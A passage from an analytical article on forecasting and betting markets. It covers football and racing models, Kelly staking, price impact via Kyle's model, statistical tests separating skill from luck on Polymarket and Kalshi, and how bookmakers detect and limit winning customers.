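This small adjustment can change whether a bet is worth placing. At decimal odds of 3.7, a bet on the draw breaks even if the draw has a 27.0% chance. The bet has an expected loss under the simpler model, but an expected gain of 5.3% under the adjusted one.

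Teams also improve and decline, so Dixon and Coles gave older matches less weight when estimating the ratings. A match's weight halved roughly every year.

They fitted the model to English league and cup matches from 1992 to 1995 and tested it on bookmakers' odds for 1995–96. The rule was to bet only when the model's probability exceeded the bookmaker's by a large enough ratio. This rule produced a positive return, even though bookmakers' margins were then around 11%. That was a good result for a model that used only past scores, but the test covered a single season, and a strict threshold leaves few bets to judge by.

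Anyone, including bookmakers, could use the model after 1997. *Forecasting Soccer Matches With Betting Odds* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2023) sorted every available bet on 84,230 European matches between 2011 and 2022 by its implied probability. At average closing odds for a home win, away win or draw, the tenth of bets least likely to win lost 17%, and the tenth most likely to win lost 2%. A model now has to overcome losses of that size before it makes a profit.

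### Football syndicates and trading firms

Two London companies, Smartodds and Starlizard, are the best-known professional users of football models. Matthew Benham founded Smartodds in 2004, after working with Tony Bloom, who founded Starlizard in 2006. Both firms employ statisticians and analysts to estimate the chances of each result, and sell their work to bettors, including their owners.

Syndicates can bet on a large scale because of the **Asian handicap** market, in which the stronger team starts with a goal deficit. Hegarty and Whelan explain that specialist bookmakers such as Pinnacle charge low margins and accept syndicates' bets, then use those bets to make their odds more accurate. The closing odds showed no favourite-longshot bias and gave unbiased estimates of how often bets won, so a simple rule such as backing favourites wouldn't make money. A syndicate would need information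 that the closing odds don't reflect, or would need to bet before the odds reflect it.

The public evidence that these firms' clients win is indirect. A consultancy's accounts show its fees but not its clients' winnings. Bloom has put hundreds of millions of pounds into Brighton & Hove Albion, the football club he owns, and Benham bought Brentford. That much money is hard to explain without successful betting, but Bloom has also played poker professionally and run gambling businesses, so no one can calculate a betting edge from his wealth.

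Susquehanna, an American trading firm, entered sports betting in 2016 through an Irish subsidiary, Nellie Analytics. Trading firms already have the staff and computers to price thousands of uncertain events a day, and sports odds resemble the options that Susquehanna trades. Its entry is evidence that a well-informed company expected to make money from sports betting, but there is little information about whether it did.

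### Failures, and the failures nobody recorded

Benter's team also spent three summers on baseball, during Hong Kong racing's off-season, and only broke even. This was probably because baseball's statistics are unusually detailed, public and well studied, which left little for the team to add. A shortage of results can't have been the problem, since Major League Baseball plays more than 2,000 games a season. The same people had already succeeded at racing, so their baseball record is probably the best available evidence that an edge depends on the market as well as on the modeller's skill.

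To break even, a model must also forecast well enough to cover the bookmaker's margin, and many published models don't. Bolton and Chapman's unfiltered betting rules all lost money. *Winning the Race* (2025), a thesis that applied machine learning to the Hong Kong pools, reports a mean internal rate of return of 4.46% over 100 simulated tests. But that figure comes from the best of several settings, a weakness it shares with Bolton and Chapman's filters. The strategy's results also varied widely, and the simulated bets could not move the odds as real bets could have.

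The larger difficulty is **survivorship bias**, because losing teams close down and leave few records, while winning teams attract reporters, tax inspectors and rivals. If 1,000 teams had no edge and each had an even chance of making a profit each season, about 31 would win all five of their first five seasons and about 188 would win at least four. Benter's four winning seasons out of five would be weak evidence of an edge without his accuracy tests and Woods's separate success.

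Some reported wins are also made up. Racing Post's *Court hears of defendant's lavish lifestyle funded by £9m fake-syndicate fraud* reports that The Edge, an Australian betting club Bill Vlahos ran between 2008 and 2013, was a Ponzi scheme, which pays old investors with new investors' money. Its investors believed they were earning "spectacular" returns. Vlahos pleaded guilty to fraud charges covering A$17.5 million.

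### Which conditions the winners shared

| Case | Data others had not used | Fast, frequent results | Unskilled crowd or weak prices | Large stakes accepted | Few rival models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benter and Woods, Hong Kong | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Computer Group | Public data, rarely put into a computer | Yes | Yes, in college games | Only across many bookmakers | Yes |
| Ranogajec | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes, with rebates | No |
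| Smartodds and Starlizard | Probably | Yes | Less so | Yes, on Asian handicaps | No |
| Benter, baseball | Probably not | Yes | Probably not | Unclear | Probably not |

Every success had frequent results and some way of betting large sums. Frequent results let a team test its model and recover from bad luck, but they are not enough, since the baseball failure had them too. The ability to bet large sums may be common to the successes partly because of how the cases were chosen. A model that won $20,000 a year from small bets could be just as accurate, but probably nobody would have written about it.

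Baseball betting models seem to have lacked information that wasn't already reflected in the price. Each winning betting team appears to have had some, though it rarely came from secret facts. Kent, like Benter, got it from laborious work on public information.

Betting models don't seem to need an unskilled crowd or a lack of rivals to win. Ranogajec bet against other computer teams, and the football syndicates face each other as well as capable bookmakers. But both conditions probably affect how large the edge is and how good a model has to be. Kent could start with a program built by one person, whereas later teams employed dozens of people to find smaller errors in the prices.

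## How much can a better forecaster win before its own bets move the price?

An edge is the profit per unit staked, so a forecaster's total profit also depends on how much they can stake. A bettor with little money is limited by how much they can safely risk, while a rich bettor is limited by **price impact**, the change in price that their own stake causes. Every extra dollar on a horse shortens its odds, until they are too short to be worth taking. An edge's **capacity** is the most money it can earn in a market before that point.

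### How much of the bank to stake

For a single bet at fixed odds, the Kelly rule is

fraction of the bank to stake = advantage / (dividend − 1).

The dividend is the total paid back per unit staked if the bet wins, and the advantage is the expected profit per unit staked at that dividend. Benter's example is a horse with a 6% chance of winning and a dividend of 20. Each dollar staked returns 0.06 × 20 = $1.20 on average, so the advantage is 0.20 and the stake is 0.20/(20 − 1), about 1.05% of the bank. An even-money bet with the same advantage would justify staking 20%, because it loses far less often.

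The rule requires knowing the advantage, but a bettor has only a model's estimate of it. Benter warned that a Kelly bettor's bank will shrink if the bettor overestimates the advantage more than twofold. On a longshot, a small error in the probability can double the estimated advantage. Giving the 6% horse a 7% chance, for example, raises the estimate from 20% to 40%. The table shows what each dollar in the bank would typically become after 1,000 such bets, with stakes at the full Kelly amount and at half of it.

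| Chance the bettor gives the horse (true chance 6%) | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $2.70 | $2.13 |
| 7% | $1.21 | $2.70 |
| 8% | $0.14 | $2.18 |

With an estimate of 8%, the full Kelly bettor typically loses 86% of the bank, even though each bet has a positive expected return. The half Kelly bettor gives up some growth if the estimate is right, but does far better if it is too high. The estimate tends to be too high on the bets a model selects, as Benter's data showed, so professionals have good reason to bet only a fraction of the Kelly amount.

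They also do it to avoid large swings. *Managing losses in exotic horse race wagering* says that even with correct estimates, a full Kelly bettor has about a 10% chance of seeing their wealth fall at some point to a tenth of its present level. Half Kelly, which the paper says is popular among gamblers, cuts that chance to roughly 0.1% for a long series of small bets.

### When the stake moves the odds

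The Kelly formula also assumes that the bettor's stake doesn't change the dividend. *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (2017) states this assumption and describes it as reasonable for someone with modest wealth betting in a major market. It soon fails for a successful syndicate, whose bets grow large enough to change the dividend.

Suppose Benter's horse runs in a race with a $100,000 pool and a 17% takeout, which reproduce his figures. Winning bets share $83,000, so a dividend of 20 means that the public has put $4,150 on the horse. A new bet of b dollars adds to the pool, but it also adds to the number of dollars sharing the payout. The dividend becomes

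D(b) = 0.83 × (100,000 + b) / (4,150 + b),

and the expected profit is

profit(b) = b × [0.06 × D(b) − 1] = b × (830 − 0.9502b) / (4,150 + b).

| Bet | Dividend | Edge | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 19.55 | 17.3% | $17 |
| $277 | 18.80 | 12.8% | $35 |
| $416 | 18.25 | 9.5% | $40 |
| $600 | 17.58 | 5.5% | $33 |
| $873 | 16.67 | 0% | $0 |
| $1,000 | 16.28 | −2.3% | −$23 |

Expected profit peaks at about $40, with a bet of $416. Beyond that, each extra dollar reduces the payout on the dollars already staked by more than it is expected to earn. A bet of $277 has 90% of the maximum expected profit with a third less money at risk, so it is usually the better choice.

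A bettor doesn't need to be very rich to reach these limits. With a bank of $40,000, applying the Kelly formula to the dividend of 20 gives a stake of about $420, slightly past the point where expected profit peaks. With a bank of $83,000, it gives a stake large enough to eliminate the entire edge.

If the public has bet S dollars on a horse and each extra dollar would return R dollars on average at the current odds, the most profitable bet is about S(√R − 1) and its expected profit is about S(√R − 1)². For Benter's horse this gives $396 and $38, close to the exact answers. Doubling the pool doubles the profit. Halving the edge cuts the profit by about three-quarters, because the bettor earns less on each dollar and can also stake fewer of them. So when rivals correct part of a pricing error, the profit shrinks by a larger proportion than the error does.

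Benter estimated that the maximum profit in a betting market is 0.25% to 0.5% of turnover. Hong Kong's bettors staked roughly $10 billion a year in the 1990s, so the limit there would have been $25 million to $50 million a year. He won more than $50 million in 1996–97, so either his estimate was slightly low or he could have won little more. Rebates raise the limit by lowering the effective takeout.

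A forecaster can win much less in smaller markets. Half of Kalshi's contracts attract less than about $9,000 in total stakes, so a 0.5% share would be at most about $45. The share could be higher on Kalshi because its charges are lower than a racing pool's, but one AI trader still grew too large for the easy profits there. A forecaster's winnings can therefore depend more on the size of the market than on the quality of the forecasts.

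### Why combination bets help

A bettor who combines several races in one bet multiplies the public's errors but pays the takeout only once. Suppose two races each have a horse like Benter's, which has a true chance of 6% but attracts 4.15% of the public's money. A single bet on both to win, in a pool with the same takeout, would return about 1.73 per unit staked on average, against 1.20 for a bet on either horse alone. This assumes that the chance the public's betting gives the pair is the product of the chances it gives each horse.

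The edge is much larger, but the expected profit is smaller. In a $100,000 pool for the pair of races, the public would have only $172 on that combination. The best bet would be $55, for an expected profit of $17, compared with $40 from one horse in a win pool. Combination bets add capacity mainly because there are so many of them. Two races with 12 runners each have 144 possible pairs of winners, and a computer can price them all and place small bets on the good ones.

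### How much does a profitable bet reveal?

A bet that moves the price also tells other people something. The economist Albert Kyle modelled the trade-off between earning a profit and giving away information. His setting is a financial market with three kinds of trader, as Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, describes it:

- One informed trader knows what an asset will turn out to be worth, v. Everyone else knows only that v follows a normal distribution, with mean p₀ and variance Σ₀.
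- Uninformed traders buy and sell at random. Their net order, u, is normal with mean zero and variance σᵤ², and has no connection to v.
- Competing market makers see the total order, y = x + u, where x is the informed trader's order. They can't see x and u separately. They set the price equal to the expected value of the asset given y, so on average they break even.

Suppose market makers raise the price by λ for each unit of net buying, so that p = p₀ + λy. The informed trader expects random orders to cancel out on average and therefore expects a profit of (v − p₀ − λx)x. This is largest at

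x = (v − p₀) / (2λ).

The market makers, for their part, must choose λ so that the price is right on average given how the informed trader behaves. Only one value satisfies both conditions. *Liquidity Premium and Investment Horizons* (2026) restates the solution as

λ = √Σ₀ / (2σᵤ), expected profit = (v − p₀)² / (4λ), remaining variance = Σ₀ / 2.

If an asset is priced at $50, its true value has a standard deviation of $10 and the uninformed traders' net order has a standard deviation of 10,000 shares, then λ is $0.0005 per share. A trader who knows that the asset is worth $60 buys 10,000 shares and expects to pay $55 for each and make $50,000. If the uninformed traders sell a net 10,000 shares, the total order is zero, the price stays at $50 and the profit doubles to $100,000. If they buy a net 10,000, the price rises to $60 and the trader makes nothing.

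Kyle's best-known result is that one round of trading reveals half of the private information, in the sense that it halves the market's variance for the asset's value. The trader could buy more and push the expected price closer to $60, but would then pay more for every share. Benter's bettor faces the same problem, and the $416 bet uses up about half of the edge.

The informed trader profits at the expense of uninformed traders and hides its orders among theirs. If the uninformed traders trade twice as much, market makers move the price half as far for each share. The informed trader then buys twice as many shares and earns twice as much, while the price reflects exactly as much of the informed trader's information as before. A forecaster can therefore earn more when a crowd bets heavily for fun.

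### Trading slowly

Kyle then lets the informed trader act over many rounds. As the rounds become more frequent, the trader's expected profit approaches twice the profit from a single round. The trader buys early shares at lower prices and pays higher prices only for later ones, whereas in a single round the whole order goes through at one price. The trader's information enters the price at a steady rate, and by the end of trading the price reflects all of it.

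Kyle's trader also profits more by making small trades now and large ones later if he expects the market to absorb large orders better later. Tsang and Yang (2026), in *The Anatomy of Polymarket*, estimated λ for Polymarket's market on the 2024 American presidential election. It fell from about 0.518 in the early months to 0.01 by October, so a given order moved the price far less by then. Someone who knew in January who would win would have had a strong reason to wait, unless someone else was about to find out.

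A French trader known as Théo placed about $30 million on Donald Trump in that market. He used several accounts and many small transactions, which he said helped to keep the price from rising. One account made over 450 bets in ten hours, ranging from $5 to tens of thousands of dollars (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *The French ‘whale’ who made massive pro-Trump bets is only doing it*). A less patient user bought $3 million of Trump shares on October 25, when there were few sell orders to match, and briefly pushed the price to 99 cents, according to DL News.

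Théo lowered his costs by splitting his bets into small transactions, but he was still noticed. The Wall Street Journal reported that a handful of large bets were skewing the odds, and Polymarket contacted him. Polymarket settles trades on a public blockchain, where a long run of purchases in one direction is easy to spot. In Kyle's model, too, the informed trader's orders keep going in the same direction, while the random orders cancel out.

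Other traders didn't simply accept Théo's opinion, however. Tsang and Yang found that traders on the other side countered the large October bets. The market makers in Kyle's model know how likely an order is to come from someone informed, but Polymarket's users had to guess whether Théo knew something, was overconfident or wanted to influence the election.

### Where betting departs from the model

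Racing pools remove most of the benefit of trading slowly. Every winning ticket gets the same final dividend, so splitting a $416 bet into a hundred pieces saves nothing. The bettor instead has a reason to bet late, when rivals have no time to react to the changed odds. The takeout, the track's cut of the pool, also stops informed betting from moving the odds all the way to a horse's true chance. Benter's best bet raises the horse's share of the pool from 4.15% to 4.55%. Even a bettor who kept betting until the edge was gone would stop at 4.98%, although the horse's true chance is 6%.

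A bookmaker can see who placed each bet, so an informed customer can't hide among anonymous orders. The Computer Group had to disguise its bets by placing them through people with no visible connection to it. A bookmaker that can't identify its informed customers can protect itself by offering everyone worse odds. Bartlett summarises a model by the economist Hyun Song Shin in which this defence produces the favourite-longshot bias, even if the public has no bias of its own. If too many customers have inside information, the bookmaker in Shin's model stops taking bets.

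Kalshi's uninformed traders also differ from those in Kyle's model, because they lean towards Yes instead of trading at random. Bartlett found that market makers earned 1.91 cents per contract in markets about a particular company or person. They won on 63.4% of contracts, which more than made up for losing an average of 23.13 cents on each losing contract and gaining only 16.34 cents on each winning one. In markets on subjects such as share indices and inflation, where inside information matters less, they earned 0.82 cents per contract. Because they make a profit, they can probably afford to lose more to informed traders than the market makers in Kyle's model, who only break even.

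Kyle's model has no trading costs, so his trader acts on even the smallest error in the price. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, examined 600 Polymarket markets and found that the gap between the best buying and selling prices was typically about 4% of the price for contracts near 50 cents, and about 18% for those below 10 cents. For heavily traded American shares, it is a small fraction of 1%. On Polymarket, a forecaster gives up half of the gap by entering a position at the quoted price. A large order also has to be filled partly at worse prices, because in a typical market the best price level held only about 14% of the quantity available at the ten best levels.

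The trader in Kyle's model also knows the asset's exact value, doesn't mind risk and has no rivals. A forecaster has an uncertain estimate and a limited bankroll, so the Kelly limit may restrict its bets long before price impact does. Waiting is riskier when rivals have similar forecasts, because any of them may bet first. If the price moves against the forecaster, someone else may know more, so the forecaster should sometimes revise its estimate instead of buying more at the better price.

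Researchers have had mixed success in finding Kyle's price rule in prediction market data. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) estimated mostly negative values of λ for 2022 to 2026, which would mean that buying pushed prices down. It attributed this to ordinary price responses breaking down as contracts approach settlement at $0 or $1. Estimates of λ can also be wrong because researchers misidentify whether the buyer or the seller started a trade. Dubach found that trade directions inferred from changes in Polymarket's public order book matched the true ones only about 59% of the time. Correcting them reversed the sign of λ in 60% of the markets he could compare in one week and 43% in the next.

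Bartlett's results are more reliable on this point, because Kalshi records which side started each trade. Orders moved prices more in markets about a particular company or person, where someone is more likely to have private information, and almost all of the movement was permanent. One of these markets was on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. His stepson had mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and members of the fraternity bought No. The price of Yes fell from roughly 70 cents to 30, and the market settled at No.

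## How long does it take to tell skill from luck?

A forecaster who bets small amounts may hardly move the price, so an observer often has only a list of bets and results to judge by. Those results reflect both luck and the forecaster's edge, which is why even Benter's team had a losing season.

### Judging by profits

Suppose a bettor stakes one unit at a time at even money, with a 51.5% chance of winning each bet and so an edge of 3%. The average profit per bet is 0.03 units, while the standard deviation, which measures how far single results typically fall from the average, is almost exactly 1. After 100 bets the bettor expects to be 3 units ahead, but luck typically shifts the total by 10 units in either direction. After 10,000 bets the expected profit is 300 units, and luck typically shifts the total by only 100. *The fair reward problem* (2019) gives the general rule that skill's part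 of a record grows in proportion to time, while luck's part grows with the square root of time.

Statisticians often want an average to be at least two standard errors above zero before they rule out luck. The standard error is the standard deviation σ divided by the square root of the number of bets n. A bettor with an edge of e can expect to reach that standard when e = 2σ/√n, which gives

n = (2σ/e)².

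With σ = 1 and e = 0.03, n is about 4,400. Making one such bet on every race in Hong Kong, a bettor would need more than nine seasons. Even then the bettor has only a 50% chance of passing, because luck is as likely to leave the record below its expected level as above it. An 80% chance takes about 9,000 bets.

Long odds raise the number further. A bet at decimal odds of O with a probability p of winning has a payout variance of O²p(1 − p), as Hegarty and Whelan note. An edge of e means that p = (1 + e)/O, so the number of bets becomes

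n = 4(1 + e)(O − 1 − e)/e².

| Decimal odds | Edge of 3% | Edge of 5% | Edge of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (even money) | 4,400 | 1,600 | 400 |
| 5 | 18,200 | 6,600 | 1,700 |
| 10 | 41,100 | 15,000 | 3,900 |
| 20 | 86,800 | 31,800 | 8,300 |

In *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017) averaged the football odds of up to 32 bookmakers, rather than building a model of the game, and bet whenever one bookmaker's odds were far enough above the average. They made a return of 6.2% over 672 bets, 407 on paper and 265 with their own money. Bets placed at random would have done as well about one time in 11, which is too often to rule out luck by the usual standard of one in 20.

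The formula suggests they needed about 1,400 bets at their typical odds of 2.3, roughly twice as many as they had. Bookmakers restricted their accounts before they reached that number, so the bookmakers clearly weren't waiting for profits to prove skill. A ten-year simulation of the same strategy returned 3.5% over 56,435 bets, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers chose the strategy's cut-off by comparing simulated results.

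### Judging by the closing price

An observer can tell skill from luck much faster by looking at how the odds moved after each bet than by looking at who won. If a bettor took odds of 2.10 on a team and the fair closing odds were 2.00, the bettor's odds were 2.10/2.00 − 1 = 5% better. If the closing odds are accurate, the bettor's expected profit is also 5% of the stake.

Suppose a bettor's gains over the closing price average 2%, with a standard deviation of 5%. The same formula gives

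n = (2 × 5/2)² = 25 bets.

Showing a 2% edge from profits at even money would take 10,000 bets, 400 times as many as showing it from price movements. Profits are noisier because each bet wins or loses the whole stake, whereas a price usually moves by a few per cent.

*Closing Line Value (CLV) demystified by expert Joseph Buchdahl* puts the typical spread of these gains at about 10% for even-money bets. Buchdahl, a gambling author, estimates that a bettor with a 5% gain could demonstrate skill in perhaps 50 bets, whereas demonstrating it from profits would take several thousand. The formula gives 16 bets at two standard errors, so he seems to require about 3.5.

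The comparison has to use fair closing odds, with the bookmaker's margin removed. Whelan's *The Truth about Closing Line Value* used the odds on offer at the close, which include that margin, for 3,670 professional basketball games. It sorted earlier odds into ten groups by how much they beat the close. Three of the five groups that beat the close made no profit, and a group that beat it by 5% on average made only 0.2%.

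This result is close to what the test predicts, although Whelan presents it as a warning against the test. His bookmakers' margin was 4.5%, so a bet at odds 5% better than the closing odds should return 1.05 × 0.955 = 1.003 per unit staked, a profit of 0.3%. A bettor who beat the quoted closing odds by 2% might show this convincingly in 25 bets and still lose 2.6% on average.

### How accurate is the closing price?

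For football, the evidence mostly suggests that closing odds are accurate. Kaunitz and colleagues grouped 479,440 matches by their average closing odds and compared the odds with the results. In a straight-line fit across the groups, the odds accounted for 99.9% of the variation in home-win rates and 99.5% of the variation in draw rates. This shows excellent calibration overall, but the odds can still be wrong about the particular matches a skilled bettor picks.

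Betting also seems to add information before the close. *An intra-week efficiency analysis of bookie-quoted NFL betting lines in NYC* (Miller and Rapach, 2013) studied three successive point spreads for professional American football games. A single person set the first, bets from eight to ten people shaped the second, and the wider public shaped the last. Miller and Rapach tested whether one spread contained information that another lacked, and found that the spreads became more informative during the week.

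Buchdahl reports directly testing whether a better price leads to profit. His system compares other bookmakers' odds with those of Pinnacle, the bookmaker that accepts syndicates' bets. Over nearly 20,000 bets, the expected return was 4.0% and the actual return was 3.4%. Luck can easily explain the difference. His article appears on the site of a company that sells a tool based on Pinnacle's odds, so it isn't disinterested evidence.

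Some closing prices are clearly biased, though. Hegarty and Whelan found that bets on the least likely football results lost 17%, while the bookmakers' average margin implied a loss of about 6.5%. Those results therefore happened about 11% less often than the odds implied, even after removing the margin. Someone who backed them at prices 10% better than the closing odds without the margin would still have lost around 2%. Asian handicap odds are a better benchmark because they lack this bias.

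Beating the closing price isn't always a sign of skill at forecasting games. *Asset Pricing and Sports Betting* (Moskowitz, 2021), which covers more than 100,000 betting contracts in four American sports, found that prices overreact to teams' recent form. This overreaction moved prices between the open and the close, and the results of the games then completely reversed the movement. A bettor who backed teams in good recent form early would therefore have beaten the close just by anticipating other bettors. The effect was too small to cover betting costs, but it could still mislead an observer who accepts 25 bets as enough evidence of skill.

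The last price before a game is not always the most accurate forecast. *Inefficient Forecasts at the Sportsbook* examined 3,681 baseball games and found that, for weekend day games, prices at the start were significantly worse forecasts than prices 90 minutes earlier. A surge of bets from casual bettors just before the game might explain this.

A bettor can also move the closing price. When the Computer Group bet on a team only to move the point spread, those bets would have looked skilful if betting had closed right afterwards. Conversely, a skilled bettor can look unskilled if the closing price never reflects what they know. Buchdahl notes that people with original models may not beat the close at first, because bookmakers haven't yet noticed that their bets are informative.

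The test doesn't work for bettors in a racing pool, such as Benter, because they are always paid at the closing price. In a prediction market, if news arrives gradually, the last price before settlement is close to $0 or $1, so comparing a trader's price with it is little different from counting wins. An observer has to choose an earlier cut-off, before the outcome becomes obvious.

### When most winners are lucky

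A bettor with no edge will finish at least two standard errors ahead only 2.3% of the time. But if skill is rare, lucky bettors can still outnumber skilled ones among those who finish that far ahead.

Suppose 100,000 people each make 4,400 even-money bets. One in 1,000 has a 3% edge and the rest have none. About 50 of the 100 skilled bettors pass the test, along with about 2,270 of the other 99,900. Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation in probabilities:

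P(skilled | pass) = P(pass | skilled) × P(skilled) / P(pass)

= (0.5 × 0.001) / (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.0228 × 0.999) ≈ 2%.

So about 98% of those who pass were merely lucky. A stricter standard solves the problem but takes longer. Each number of bets in the table is the minimum that gives a skilled bettor an even chance of passing.

| Standard | Bets each | Skilled bettors who pass | Unskilled bettors who pass | Share of passes that are skilled |
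|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard errors | 4,400 | 50 | 2,270 | 2% |
| 3 standard errors | 10,000 | 50 | 135 | 27% |
| 4 standard errors | 17,800 | 50 | 3 | 94% |

The same correction applies to the closing-price test, but the stricter standard is practical there. Reaching four standard errors would take 100 bets instead of 25.

The calculation assumes that unskilled bettors break even, but most lose. At the standard American price they lose 4.5% on average, so a 3% profit over 4,400 bets would be more than five standard errors above their expected result, and hardly any of them would be that lucky. People who shop around for the best odds come much closer to breaking even. When Kaunitz and colleagues simulated random bets at the best odds available during their live test, the average loss was only 0.7%. The table is a reasonable guide for bettors like these.

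### Many forecasters at once

The best record in a large group may also be due to luck. ForecastBench, a public benchmark for AI forecasters, has 527 entries on its leaderboard. If none had any skill and their results were independent, about 12 would still pass a test for skill set at two standard errors, and there would be an even chance that at least one would pass at three.

One remedy is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of forecasters. With 527 forecasters, a 5% rate becomes about 0.01% for each, so a forecaster must beat chance by 3.7 standard errors to count as skilled. This nearly eliminates false alarms but also rejects many skilled forecasters.

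**False-discovery control** is less severe. It limits the expected share of mistakes among the forecasters who pass, instead of trying to prevent any mistake at all. The usual method, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, starts from each forecaster's p-value, the chance that luck alone would produce a record at least as good. The observer sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

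k-th smallest p-value ≤ (k/m) × q,

and accepts the first k forecasters. Here q is the tolerated share of false discoveries.

In a group of ten forecasters, four have p-values below 5% (0.1%, 0.8%, 1.9% and 4.1%). With q at 5%, the limits for these four are 0.5%, 1.0%, 1.5% and 2.0%, so only the first two pass. Testing each forecaster separately at 5% would accept all four, while dividing the error rate by ten would accept only the first.

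Bets on the same event win or lose together, so the p-values are often wrong, and sorting them doesn't fix that. The hundreds of bets that Théo placed on Trump count as roughly one bet in a test of skill.

*Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2026) studied 1,101 successful Polymarket accounts and used simulations to test the effect of accounting for links between bets on the same event. A version of false-discovery control designed for related tests kept the share of discoveries that were false between 0.4% and 0.6% when it treated those bets as a block. Ignoring the links raised that share to between 12.5% and 39.4%.

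They also found that an account's profit in one week was a weak predictor of its profit the next. When accounts with no profit or loss were excluded, a forecast based on the previous week's result had a Brier score of 0.2459, barely better than the 0.2480 from giving every account the same chance of a profit.

Gomez-Cram and colleagues ran the largest search for skill on Polymarket, covering 1.72 million accounts. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes their method. For each account, the researchers created 10,000 random versions that kept its choice of events, stakes, prices and timing but randomly switched which side it took on each event. They counted an account as skilled if its real profit beat at least 95% of its random versions. By this standard, 3.14% of accounts were skilled, while another 29% made money but could have been lucky.

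Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, summarises the result as about 3% of accounts earning profits persistently. That percentage alone can't establish persistence, since up to 5% of accounts would pass if everyone picked sides at random. The better evidence is that 44% of the accounts that passed on one set of events passed again on a separate set. Unskilled accounts should repeat at most 5% of the time, so at least 41% of the accounts that passed the first time must have had a real advantage. That would be roughly 1% of all accounts, much higher than a base rate of one in 1,000. However, the two sets came from a random split of the same period, so the result doesn't show how long an advantage lasts.

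The method requires at least ten events, so it can't catch someone who trades on a secret once. In April 2026, American prosecutors charged a soldier, Gannon Van Dyke, with using classified information about an operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000 on Polymarket. The method classified three suspicious accounts in markets on the operation as lucky, including one whose profit matched the figure in the indictment.

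### Which test can an outsider run?

Detecting skill with Benter's measure, the information a forecast adds to the price, usually takes longer than with the closing-price test but less time than with profits. The measure depends on results, as profits do, but the operator's charges don't obscure part of the forecaster's advantage.

A bettor with a 3% edge at the standard American price wins 53.95% of bets. Breaking even takes 52.4%, so it takes about 4,000 bets for the bettor's profit to reach two standard errors above zero. Without the bookmaker's margin, the price implies a 50% chance, and the bettor's win rate should be two standard errors above that after only about 640 bets. Larger disagreements with the price can be detected in fewer bets. Benter's published scores imply that his model's information would typically have been detectable within about 50 ten-runner races, while the newspaper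 tipsters' would have taken thousands.

| Test | Bets needed for this bettor | What can mislead it | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit record | About 4,000 | Luck, good execution, inside information | Bets, prices and results |
| Closing-price comparison | About 11, if gains average 3% with a 5% spread | Price impact, overreaction by the crowd, information the market never learns | Bets with times, and closing prices |
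| Information beyond the price | About 640 | Known biases in the price, inside information | Forecasts, or at least the side taken, with prices and results |

Traders can profit without being better forecasters. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises Joshua Della Vedova's study of 222 million trades. Casual traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders were right about half the time and earned $133 million. Della Vedova attributes the difference to execution, such as waiting for a good price. A trader who is right half the time makes money if each contract costs less than 50 cents and pays $1 when right.

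A trader can seem to have information that the price lacks when they are only exploiting a simple bias in the price. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that Polymarket traders at every level of experience lost money on longshots, so an account that only sold longshots might appear well informed. An observer should correct the price for such biases before crediting anyone with new information.

None of the three tests requires access to the bettor's model. If a forecaster publishes probabilities, an outsider can simulate the bets. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Sethi et al., 2026) does this for American elections. A trader who followed FiveThirtyEight's Senate forecasts would have earned 5 cents per dollar, and one who followed The Economist's would have lost 7 cents. A trader who believed Polymarket's prices and bet against Kalshi's would have made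 73 cents per dollar on the national presidential contest, but a single result is almost no evidence of skill.

When the forecaster publishes nothing, the closing-price comparison is the best way to screen many accounts quickly. An outsider can then check whether the few accounts that stand out pick winners more often than the prices implied. Outsiders can do both on Polymarket because the *Polymarket-v1 Database* contains 1.2 billion trades from November 2022 to April 2026. The main obstacle there is that one person can use several accounts, as Théo did, which leaves each account with a shorter record. The public can't see individual bets at a bookmaker, so only the bookmaker can run these tests.

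## How do bookmakers spot and restrict customers who win?

A bookmaker knows who placed each bet, when and at what odds, and a few hours later it also knows the closing odds. By comparing the two sets of odds, it can judge a customer long before the customer's profits are enough to distinguish skill from luck. The best evidence that bookmakers do this comes from Massachusetts, where the state regulator asked every licensed operator how its customers' odds compared with the closing odds. A memo in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) reports that customers who consistently beat the closing odds were more likely to have a reduced maximum stake, while those who didn't were more likely to have a raised one. The memo does not give the strength of this link.

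### What gives a customer away

Dustin Gouker, a consultant to the regulator, listed the usual reasons for restricting a customer: winning, beating the closing price, arbitrage, courtsiding, and betting by software or for a syndicate. Two of these, arbitrage and courtsiding, take no forecasting skill. **Arbitrage** means backing every outcome of an event with bookmakers whose odds disagree. If one bookmaker offers 2.10 on a tennis player and another offers 2.05 on the opponent, a bettor who splits the stake correctly earns 3.7% whoever wins. **Courtsiding** means watching an event in person and betting on what has just happened before the bookmaker's data feed catches up.

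Bookmakers give similar reasons when they notify customers of limits. Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain* quotes a DraftKings notice about activity "indicative of targeting perceived market inefficiency". In most of the Fanatics notices the site saw, the company told customers their bets resembled those of a network of people it had already restricted. According to Blockport's *Massachusetts requires sportsbooks to disclose betting limits*, FanDuel cited "pricing inefficiencies and/or market timing", and BetMGM warned that betting on "low-volume or unusual markets" could lead to limits. Bets on obscure markets probably attract attention because bookmakers put less work into pricing those markets and casual customers rarely bet on them.

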